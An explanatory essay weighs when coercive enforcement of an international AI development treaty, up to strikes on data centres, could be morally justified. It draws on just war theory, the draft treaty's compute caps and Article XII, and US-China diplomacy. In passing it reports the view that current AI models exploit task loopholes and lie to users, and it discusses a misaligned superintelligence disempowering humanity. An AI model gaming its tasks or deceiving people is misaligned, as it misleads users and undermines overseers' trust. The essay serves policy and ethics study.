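# When Coercive Enforcement of an AI Development Treaty Could Be Morally Justified

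## What an AI development treaty would forbid and how it could be enforced

An AI development treaty is an agreement among states that limits the training of, or research towards, more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. No such treaty is in force, but some researchers have published proposals that would allow member states to enforce the limits by coercion, which means making a violator stop by imposing or threatening harm. The harm could be economic, such as sanctions, or physical, such as the seizure of computer chips, cyber sabotage and military strikes. Philosophers and lawyers have long-established standards for judging when a state may resort to armed force. How those standards apply to an AI treaty depends a good deal on what the treaty forbids and who may act when somebody breaks it.

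Suppose an AI development treaty caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Intelligence services in several member states find credible evidence that one government is training a model above the cap. The other members ask to inspect the data centre, and the government refuses. Nobody outside the project knows what the finished model will be able to do, and training will finish in weeks or months. What may the other states do to stop it?

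### Chips, training and FLOP

Modern AI models are neural networks. A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, developers run the model on enormous quantities of data, and a program adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs improve. A convenient unit for the amount of computation used in training is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one elementary calculation such as multiplying two numbers.

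AI chips are processors built to do many of these calculations at once. The usual chip for comparison is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 989 trillion FLOP per second. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Ten thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ in a little over a day.

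A regulator can hope to detect training on this scale because it takes so much equipment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that frontier models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, in which the Taiwanese company TSMC is the leading manufacturer. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity, and intelligence agencies probably already know where most of them are. Small clusters are harder to find. Research is even harder to detect, since a few people with ordinary computers could in principle work on a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

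A treaty that capped computing power but did not restrict research would also grow weaker every year as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. That larger amount was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025.

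### Why some researchers want a halt

The draft's four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research organisation that has warned for many years about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their main worry is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Training produces weights that nobody can read in any detail, so developers cannot check a model's goals or set them directly. Scher and colleagues note that current models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. They argue that a superintelligence with the same defects could permanently disempower humanity or kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, but Scher and colleagues hold that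 even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop.

They want a halt to cover every country because a partial one would not last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They also want the halt to come early, because no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control the use of such models as well as their creation.

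Scher and colleagues concede that a treaty would have major drawbacks. The world would give up beneficial AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could use the monitoring of chips and researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply to the last concern that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. Other researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the work of making AI safe, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. Much of the argument for enforcement depends on this disagreement, because the less likely it is that AI can be made safe without a long halt, the easier it is to defend the harm that enforcement may do.

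### The draft agreement

The proposal of November 2025 is the most detailed so far, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Its core is a set of numerical limits:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Allowed with advance reporting, monitoring, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
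| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research towards superintelligence, or research that would defeat verification | Prohibited |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever the make of the chip. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. They set the ban slightly below the frontier of mid-2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms. By then, between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people could keep using those models. Exemptions are possible for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses that officials judge safe.

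Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. It takes all its proactive decisions by consensus. Under the Council, the Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. Its director-general can change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council must also agree unanimously to any challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request, so either founding member could block an inspection of its own sites. The two countries would also verify compliance independently through their own intelligence services, because each would probably insist on doing its own analysis.

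Non-parties would have no right to AI chips or to the equipment for making them. A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and afterwards it would still be subject to enforcement, like any other non-party.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and says that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at creating it. The agreement would therefore treat a government that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to improve its weather forecasts as trying to build superintelligence. This presumption means that enforcers don't have to prove motive, which they could seldom do with evidence. But a moral case for bombing the data centre would have to rest on the actual risk from the weather model, which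 the presumption does not change.

### From the 2023 proposal to Article XII

The idea of enforcing such limits with military force reached a wide public in March 2023, when TIME magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a ceiling on computing power, tracking of all AI chips sold and no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The sentence became notorious, often repeated without the condition that states would be enforcing an international agreement. Yudkowsky did not propose that one country bomb others on its own judgement without such an agreement. Some readers thought the condition did not help much, since no existing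 treaty authorises force against a country that never signed it and has attacked nobody.

Article XII of the draft expands this sentence into nine paragraphs of legal text. Scher and colleagues call the measures "Protective Actions". They note that a treaty could leave them unstated, as similar agreements often do, but they chose to be explicit because they regard deterrence as central to the scheme.

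Paragraph 1 gives the parties' justification, which is that developing superintelligence anywhere on earth would threaten all of them. They invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter and state that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive" action. That word is questionable. In the ethics of war, preemptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen, while preventive force is used against a danger that is not yet imminent, and most writers find preventive force much harder to justify. A training run that might contribute to superintelligence several models later looks more like the preventive case.

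Paragraph 2 allows a party to act on credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside the agreement or outside it, is conducting prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence or imminently intends to. The action must be "necessary and proportionate", and parties should treat it as a last resort. Trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council or similar steps come first, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. Any single party may act without a prior vote of the Executive Council. The list of violations that permit a Protective Action leaves out Article X, which covers challenge inspections. So if a government turns inspectors away, the illegal training run would permit force, and the refusal would only strengthen the evidence of that run.

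Paragraph 3 permits cyber operations to sabotage AI development, interdiction or seizure of chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and physical disablement of facilities that directly enable AI development.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 limit how and why parties may act. Parties must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a weak promise because the needs of the operation can override the protection of bystanders. The limits on purpose are firmer. Parties may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or extracting resources, and they may not occupy territory permanently.

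Under paragraph 6, the acting state publishes a statement when it begins its action, or as soon as security permits. In it, the state explains the action's protective purpose, identifies the activities and assets it is targeting, names the conditions under which it will stop, and commits to stopping once the target meets them. Under paragraph 7, the action ends when the coalition certifies that the prohibited activity has stopped, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or the acting state itself decides that the threat has abated.

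In paragraph 8, the parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to retaliate with reprisals or sanctions. A party that later breaks the rules has at least made this promise, but nothing in the text gives the enforcers a reason to expect restraint from a non-party.

Under paragraph 9, the Executive Council reviews each Protective Action after it has been carried out. If the Council finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other violation. In another version of the text, published online as *Article XII*, the Council must also report to a Conference of the Parties, so the wider membership would at least learn the result. If the Council's consensus rule covers such findings, the United States and China, the two states most able to carry out a strike, could each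 veto a finding against itself.

### The ladder of coercion

Together with the draft's other articles, Article XII yields a ladder of measures. Scher and colleagues place ordinary pressure before Protective Actions but do not rank the Protective Actions among themselves. Arranged roughly by the physical danger each involves, the steps are:

1. Denial of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties, through export controls.
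2. Requests for clarification, challenge inspections, extra monitoring, and demands that a violator give up hardware.
3. Trade restrictions, economic sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
4. Cyber sabotage of the project.
5. Interdiction of chip shipments and seizure of chip clusters.
6. Military strikes on AI hardware and the facilities that support it.

Scher and colleagues would use sanctions, one of the lower steps, not only against violators but also to bring reluctant countries into the agreement when inducements fail. The order of the steps does not always match the amount of harm they do. Broad sanctions that last for years can hurt far more people than a narrow act of sabotage that damages some servers, so an enforcer who escalates one step at a time may not be choosing the least harmful option at each point.

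### The standards for judging force

The standards for judging whether resort to armed force is justified go by the Latin name *jus ad bellum*. Lists vary a little, but most contain these six:

- Just cause is a wrong or threat serious enough to be a reason for using force. An armed attack is the standard example.
- Legitimate authority is the standing to decide on force on behalf of others. Traditionally it belongs to governments, and private groups lack it.
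- Right intention means that those who use force are pursuing the just cause, and are not using it as cover for something else.
- Proportionality requires that the harm force does is not excessive for the harm it prevents. The reckoning includes the people at the target and also those who would suffer in any war that followed.
- Last resort requires that no less harmful measure would do well enough. A state need not first try measures that clearly could not work.
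- Prospect of success requires a reasonable chance that force will achieve its just aim.

On the traditional view, a resort to force is unjustified unless it meets all of these criteria. They were developed for war, but the same questions about cause, authority and excess apply to sanctions and sabotage, which also harm people, including some who have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm. The standard is lower for these measures, since a visa ban needs less justification than an air raid.

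Article XII covers much of this list. Paragraph 2 covers threat, standard of evidence, proportionality and last resort, and paragraph 5 covers intention. However, the article does not define "necessary", "proportionate" or "last resort", and its exception for time-sensitive situations could cover nearly every case in a field that moves this fast. Authority rests on the judgement of whichever party decides to act. The article also does not explicitly require a prospect of success. Unless "necessary" is read to include one, a state could satisfy every stated condition and still launch a strike that delayed the project by a few months and started a war.

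### Where diplomacy stands

The draft depends on the United States and China leading the coalition together. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. The two governments have since begun talking about AI, but the talks cover warnings and safeguards, not limits on training.

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a mechanism for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky reported for the Associated Press in *Bessent* (2026). Sedensky also reported that President Donald Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. China's commerce ministry described an exchange during that month's trade consultations as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue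 on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with a further exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The name is misleading for anyone who has read the draft treaty. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) explains that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase covers AI in general. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel. The summit produced no binding agreement on AI, and Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*,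 quotes Trump as wanting to leave regulation "exactly where it is".

Both governments have also taken positions that fit badly with a council of two running a worldwide ban. Stan quotes a statement by Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

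By 17 November neither government had announced a date for the next session of the Dialogue or said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again two days later, in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and he said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By late November neither side had explained how that understanding would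 work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

None of this limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. The closest thing to enforcement now in use is the first step of the ladder, export controls, which governments impose on their own, not under any AI development treaty. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. In the remarks AsiaOne carried, Bessent defended the need for American laboratories to keep their technological lead, which Scher and colleagues' agreement would require the United States to give up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

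## Whether a breach gives just cause for force

A government that trains a model above a treaty's cap gives other states up to three grounds for complaint. It has broken a promise if it had agreed to the cap, it may have put everyone at risk, and it may be about to gain power over its rivals. These grounds support very different amounts of force, though a leader announcing an attack would probably cite all three together.

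The broken promise is the easiest ground for force to prove, but it is a weak one. States break agreements on tariffs and fishing quotas fairly often, and nobody thinks the other parties may bomb them for it. A state that never joined the treaty hasn't broken a promise at all. A breach can still change what other states may reasonably infer from a government's behaviour. The political theorist Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that the military build-up of an ordinary arms race is not a threat unless it violates "some formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit".

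In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan gives an example in which a lesser offence helps justify force. A violent husband is holding his wife captive. He leaves for military service in two days, and she has good reason to fear that he will kill her before he goes. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him, but McMahan thinks that the captivity and the threat to her life together do, even while he is asleep. By holding her captive, he has made himself liable to defensive harm, which means that she would not wrong him by harming him to avert the threat. If his only offence were a false tax return, he would not be liable, because the tax return does not contribute to the danger.

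Breaches of an AI treaty could fall on either side of this distinction. Starting a training run that leads towards superintelligence adds to the danger and is also evidence of it. Filing a chip inventory late is more like the tax return. McMahan also asks that the first offence be of a kind that could be a just cause for war, even if it is too small to justify war on its own, but leaves open whether a looser connection might be enough. Training a large weather model probably would not meet this condition, even if a treaty prohibited it.

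A rival's growing power is not a just cause on these accounts. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel gave some weight to a neighbour's "augmentation of power", but Walzer, with good reason, requires actual preparation for war. Nearly everything a successful country does makes it more powerful relative to some other country, so a rule that allowed force in response to growing power would allow it almost everywhere.

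That leaves the danger. The difficulty is that nobody has attacked anybody.

### Striking before an attack

Lawyers disagree about whether the UN Charter permits even preemptive force, against an attack that is about to happen, but McMahan notes that the illegality of preventive war is not in dispute. Using force to stop a training run above the cap would normally be preventive. Even if the run ends next week, any harm would come later, from what the resulting model does or from a more capable successor.

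Walzer thinks a state may strike first, even before an attack is imminent, when it faces a sufficient threat. Such a threat has three parts: a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. His example is the Six Day War of 1967. Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. President Nasser announced that if war came, the goal would be Israel's destruction. Walzer judges Israel's first strike legitimate, although he thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the fighting. Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long, and diplomacy was making no progress.

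A dangerous training run fails the first condition because its builders have no hostile intent. They want a better product, a scientific result or a stronger economy, and if a superintelligence killed everyone it would kill them too. The run also fails the second condition, because Walzer means preparation that turns hostility into danger, and the builders' preparations aren't hostile. The third condition fits much better. If a finished model could spread by copying or act without its developers' control, states that waited for the first sign of harm might no longer be able to stop it.

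An enforcer could reply that intent matters only as evidence. McMahan takes this possibility seriously. Someone who is already attacking you may still repent, or collapse with a kidney stone, so even an attack in progress does not make harm certain, and in principle a distant threat can be more probable than a near one. On this view, strong enough technical evidence that a model would be catastrophic could stand in for hostile intent. The trouble is getting such evidence before anyone has trained the model. (Sometimes the intent would be there. If a government trained a model in order to disable another country's defences, all three of Walzer's conditions might hold, and the case would look like an ordinary military threat, with or without a treaty.)

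In a 2026 interview with William Gildea in *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, the philosopher David Rodin gives an example closer to AI. A man pulls a lever to start a machine that will kill his victim in a year's time. Rodin thinks the victim may use proportionate force now if the machine can be stopped only now. Stopping the man is not preventive in the moral sense, because he has already begun the killing.

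A developer who starts a run that will end in an uncontrolled superintelligence, with no further human decision on the way, is arguably like the man who pulls the lever of Rodin's machine. The comparison is weaker for most runs above a cap, because the man knows what his machine is for, while a developer may not know that a run will lead to catastrophe. People would also usually face several more choices between an ordinary run and a catastrophe, such as whether to release the model and whether to train a larger one. The analogy therefore supports force against the last run before superintelligence much better than against a run several models earlier, and people outside the data centre may be unable to tell the two apart.

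### Against a general permission

David Luban and Rodin have both argued against permitting preventive force whenever the danger is great enough. Someone might defend such a broad permission by saying that the old rules were made for armies and that states should now accept a new one.

Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) considers what would happen if every state followed a rule permitting preventive attack. Shue's *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (2005) applies the argument to two rivals, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling's analysis of nuclear deterrence. As long as both accept that nobody strikes first, each has little reason to expect an attack, so each is safer waiting and knows that the other is too. If they both accept preventive attack, the first state may strike because it fears the second. The second knows this, which gives it a reason to strike sooner, and the first knows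 that as well. Each may end up attacking to prevent an attack that the other would also make in self-defence.

Luban accepts a narrow doctrine of preventive war, aimed at rogue states. In the Russian edition of the article, Luban (2016) excludes threats to a country's interest in a higher standard of living, and threats whose gravity does not come from the target's intentional actions. It isn't obvious whether the second exclusion covers AI. The government trains the model on purpose, but the threat would be grave because of how the model turns out, which nobody chose. Byrne, reviewing a collection that Shue and Rodin edited, counts three other writers who accept preventive war on their own conditions, including Allen Buchanan, who would require effective institutions to regulate it.

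An AI treaty might escape the vicious circle better than a general doctrine would. Shue points out that if a state has a clear policy about whom it will attack, and sticks to it, everybody else can relax. A numerical cap provides this clarity, because a government that wants to be safe from attack can stay under the cap and let inspectors check. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues loses some of this advantage because it also permits action against a state that "imminently intends" to carry out prohibited activities, and a government cannot easily prove that it has no such intention.

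Rodin is less confident than Luban about predicting the effects of a rule over decades, so he argues from rights instead. In his view, two people start out with equal rights not to be killed, and defensive force becomes permissible when one upsets that equality by beginning to wrong the other. Rodin imagines a violently jealous husband looking through papers that include a letter revealing his wife's affair. Her lover is nearly certain that the husband will find the letter and try to kill him. Rodin thinks it would still be wrong for the lover to kill the husband first, because so far the husband has only looked through papers.

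Rodin uses what he calls the conspiracy paradox to address whether planning an attack is enough to upset the equality. Suppose a state may attack another for declaring a hostile intention and preparing to act on it. A state with a published doctrine of preventive war has also declared that it will attack and is preparing to do so, which means that, by its own standard, its enemies may attack it first.

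Article XII, the enforcement article of Scher and colleagues' draft, is a public statement of readiness to attack, so its supporters need an answer to the paradox. They could say that only an unjust threat makes a state liable, and that a threat to stop a forbidden training run is just. Rodin doubts this kind of reply, since each side in a long rivalry can say the same about the other. But a treaty can meet his demand for an observable, wrongful act by one side, because a state that exceeds a cap it agreed to does something both sides recognised in advance as wrong. The paradox is much harder to answer for a non-party, because it never agreed to the cap.

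### Who is liable to harm

A strike on a state kills individual people, and McMahan's central objection to preventive war is that most of them have done nothing yet. In one of his cases, doctors find that a five-year-old has genes that give him a greater than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. The boy already torments animals but has committed no crime. McMahan allows that society might be permitted to confine him for life. But confinement would still wrong him, because he has done nothing to lose his rights, and society would owe him compensation and as good a life as possible. He remains innocent even though the evidence that he will kill may be stronger than the evidence an actual crime would provide.

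When leaders are secretly planning a war, their soldiers on base can be in much the same position as the child. McMahan (2007), in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, says the best case for the soldiers' liability is that they chose to enlist, committed themselves to obey, and had the bad luck to serve a government that plans aggression. But some were forced to join, some would refuse to fight, and some will have left the army before the war begins, and an attacker cannot tell which soldiers these are. McMahan adds that soldiers of a peaceful democracy bear less responsibility than those who joined the army of a known aggressor, so a threat that barely justified attacking the aggressor's soldiers would not justify attacking the democracy's.

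An attack on hardware avoids part of this problem. McMahan makes this point about Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor, which targeted only the facility and was timed to spare lives. But people work in data centres and live near them, and soldiers may be guarding them. Whether an attacker would wrong these people depends on what makes a person liable to attack, and philosophers disagree about that.

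The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes several accounts of liability to defensive harm. On the culpability account, a person who poses an unjust threat is liable only if she is to blame for it. On the responsibility account, it is enough that she is morally responsible for it. One defender takes this to mean that she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that they are dangerous.

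McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, defends the responsibility account with the example of a careful driver. She maintains her car and drives attentively, but a freak event sends it towards a pedestrian, who can survive only by blowing up the car. Although the driver is not to blame, McMahan holds her liable to be killed because she chose to drive for her own ends, knowing that driving carried a tiny risk to others. He does not hold a woman liable if a terrorist has secretly wired her phone to a bomb that will kill somebody when she uses it, because she had no reason to think that making a phone call was risky. Critics say that this puts too much weight on a small difference in what the two women could foresee, and that bad luck is a poor reason for losing one's right to life.

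Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, offers a compromise. A person is liable to at most the harm she threatens multiplied by her degree of responsibility:

*maximum liability = degree of responsibility × unjust harm threatened*

Suppose that a death counts as 100 units of harm and that the driver is 5% responsible, so she is liable to 5 units. Killing her imposes 95 more. Those need a lesser-evil justification, which permits harming people who are not liable to that harm because doing so prevents far greater harm.

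To apply these accounts to a training run, suppose for the moment that the run really would cause a catastrophe and that only force can stop it. The results are roughly these:

| Person | Culpability account | McMahan | Bazargan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of state who ignores warnings and orders the breach | Liable | Liable | Liable to severe harm |
| Engineer who reasonably thinks the project safe | Not liable | Liable if she could foresee the risk | Liable in proportion to her responsibility |
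| Technician who services the cooling and does not know what the chips are training | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Nearby resident | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

The head of state is the clearest example of someone liable to attack, but is the person least likely to be in the building. Killing the leader might not stop the training run, and liability does not justify harm that achieves nothing. McMahan also warns that attacks on political leaders in general tend to backfire and weaken the useful convention against assassination.

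The engineer is the hard case. She sincerely believes that the model is safe, as the driver believed that her journey was safe. But unlike the woman with the phone, she can't plead ignorance, because experts in her field argue in public about whether its products could kill everyone, and her country may have signed a treaty about it. That makes her liable on McMahan's account. Bazargan's formula gives an odd answer at this scale. If she is 0.01% responsible for eight billion deaths, multiplying the two gives 800,000 deaths, which is far more than would be needed to make her fully liable to be killed. Either the slightest responsibility is enough for full liability when the harm is extinction, or a formula made for drivers and pedestrians needs an upper limit.

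If the technician knows that the project is secret and that his employer has turned inspectors away, his moral position is closer to the engineer's. Otherwise he is like the woman with the phone. The resident has contributed nothing. So an enforcer could justify killing the technician or the resident only as a lesser evil, and on the culpability account the same is true of the engineer. According to the Encyclopedia, victims of a lesser-evil killing keep their rights, so the harm prevented must be much greater than the harm done, and the enforcer may owe compensation afterwards. Some philosophers think the victims are even permitted to fight back.

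The run might instead be harmless. In another case from the Encyclopedia, a murderer has escaped, and his innocent identical twin comes to a homeowner's door to use the telephone. She reasonably mistakes him for the murderer and aims her shotgun at him. On the responsibility account, she is the one who is liable, because she threatens an innocent man, however good her evidence. An enforcer that bombs a harmless project on good but misleading evidence is in the same position. It may deserve to be excused, but the people it bombs are still innocent, and on this account they would be entitled to shoot down the aircraft.

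### Breach without danger

A government can breach the treaty without creating much danger. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training. Under their draft, people could keep using R1, but a government that trained an equivalent model from scratch would breach the treaty. People have used R1 for nearly two years, and it has not disempowered anyone. Algorithms have improved since its release, so a new run of the same size would produce a somewhat better model, but R1's record is good evidence that crossing 10²⁴ FLOP is not in itself catastrophic.

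Supporters of a strict cap can reasonably reply that no one knows where the danger begins, so if states wait until a particular training run is certainly dangerous, they will act too late. States therefore have to set the cap at a safe level and enforce it. If they let one government train with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the next will ask for 5 × 10²⁴, and no single increase will clearly be the fatal one. Criminal law similarly makes conspiracy a crime so that police can intervene before the planned crime happens.

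The reply is a good argument for having a line and responding whenever someone crosses it, but a much less convincing one for killing people who cross it. A speed limit also applies to drivers who would have been safe at a higher speed, and we accept this partly because the penalty is a fine. On McMahan's account, conspirators are liable because they have done something wrongful that raises the risk of murder. The staff of a harmless weather project have raised no comparable risk. Bombing them so that other governments take the cap seriously would harm innocent people as a warning to others, which only a demanding lesser-evil justification could cover.

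A better version of the reply treats the breach as evidence. If a government carries out a run at twice the cap, announces it and admits inspectors, others have little reason for alarm. They have strong reason for alarm if it hides a run at a hundred times the cap and turns inspectors away, even though it has broken the same article. If the breach matters as evidence, its size and secrecy matter too, and the draft's presumption about motive cannot replace an argument about the actual run.

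Consent slightly strengthens the case for force, but only against states that joined the treaty. A government that signed accepted in advance that others might enforce the treaty's limits, so it has little ground to claim surprise when they seize its chips. Its technicians and their neighbours did not personally agree to that risk.

### Stopping a rival

Even when the danger is real, an enforcer might attack for another reason. Stimson (2026), in *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order*, traces the requirement of right intention to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas. For Aquinas, those who fight must intend to advance good or avoid evil. Even a state responding to a wrong fights unjustly if it acts out of cruelty or a desire to dominate.

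The test matters in practice for AI because governments want to win the race as well as survive it. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. The report recommends that officials run an exercise on when and how Washington might step in to prevent China from building AGI. The recommendation does not name the means. Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific programme, said at an online event that US agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres.

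An exercise is not an attack, and it might well persuade the participants that intervention is a bad idea. CNAS also recommends talks with China and counts loss of control over AI among the ways AGI could alter the balance of power. But in the same list of recommendations, CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Someone trying to keep a dangerous technology out of the world would not plan to acquire a copy. The main worry is that China would have AGI and the United States would not. This is the third complaint, the growth of a rival's power, which is not a just cause. The complaint is weaker still because CNAS expects that building AGI would not automatically give either country dominance.

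States usually have mixed motives, and a state with sufficient cause doesn't lose it by also being glad to see a rival set back. A fair test of an enforcer's intention is how it treats its own data centres. The draft agreement would hold the United States to the cap it enforced, so an American strike on a Chinese training run would at least not clear the way for an American run. If the United States carried out the same strike while its own laboratories trained larger models, it could not claim to be protecting the world from such models. Article XII's list of forbidden pretexts would be stronger if it also included keeping a lead in AI, the pretext most likely to tempt the parties.

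### The case against just war theory

All of this assumes that just war theory is the right framework. A pacifist would say that the discussion so far has shown why it isn't, because the people most likely to die are the least responsible and governments judge whether force is needed. McMahan observes that most citizens of most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just. He also suggests counting how many predictions about the behaviour of states in last year's newspapers came true. A preventive strike on an AI project depends on predictions about both a government and a machine that does not exist yet. Meanwhile, negotiation between the United States and China over AI has hardly begun. A pacifist can accept all this and still support a treaty and withholding chips from those who break it.

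Pope Leo XIV gave new prominence to the rejection of just war theory in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching. According to *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026), Leo wrote that the theory "has all too often been used to justify any kind of war" and is now outdated. He argued that dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness are better tools for resolving conflict. He kept a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense", and warned that AI in warfare risks "transforming defense into threat prediction". Although he was writing about weapons, the phrase also accurately describes bombing a data centre because of what a model might become.

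Catholics disagree about how much of just war theory the Pope meant to discard. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago told Reuters, in a report carried in The Express Tribune (2026), that Leo is concerned about leaders who have used the theory to justify going to war. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* argues against reading the encyclical as a repudiation of the theory, because it uses just war criteria to judge new technology. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* reads the sentence more literally, as a departure from Augustine and nearly two thousand years of Church history.

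Defenders of the tradition have two main answers. Stimson, a lawyer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues that dishonest use of a doctrine does not refute it, just as forged banknotes are no argument against money. He says the criteria should be applied more strictly, and before leaders have settled on a war. Albert, a Catholic, replies that some governments and armed groups will fight whatever the Pope says, and that refusing ever to use force can leave the vulnerable unprotected. Albert's reply is strongest against someone who means harm, so it applies poorly to an engineer who means none. Stimson's answer is better, but it makes bombing data centres harder to justify. One of the strict conditions he quotes from the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, is that the damage inflicted by the aggressor be "lasting, grave, and certain".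 Human extinction would be lasting and grave, but a training run at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP leaves it far from certain.

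## Who has the authority to enforce the treaty

Even if a training run is dangerous enough to justify force, someone has to decide that it is and act on behalf of everyone the model threatens. The obvious candidates are the UN Security Council, the council that runs the treaty, a single party acting under the treaty, and a state acting without any agreement.

Authority matters more here than in most wars because the danger is harder to see. Other countries can judge for themselves who is in the wrong when tanks cross a border, but they have to decide whether to believe a government that says another's data centre is about to produce something catastrophic.

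### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits members from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a government may not threaten force it could not lawfully use. So if striking a data centre would be illegal, publicly threatening to strike one may be illegal too, which is a problem for a treaty that relies on deterrence.

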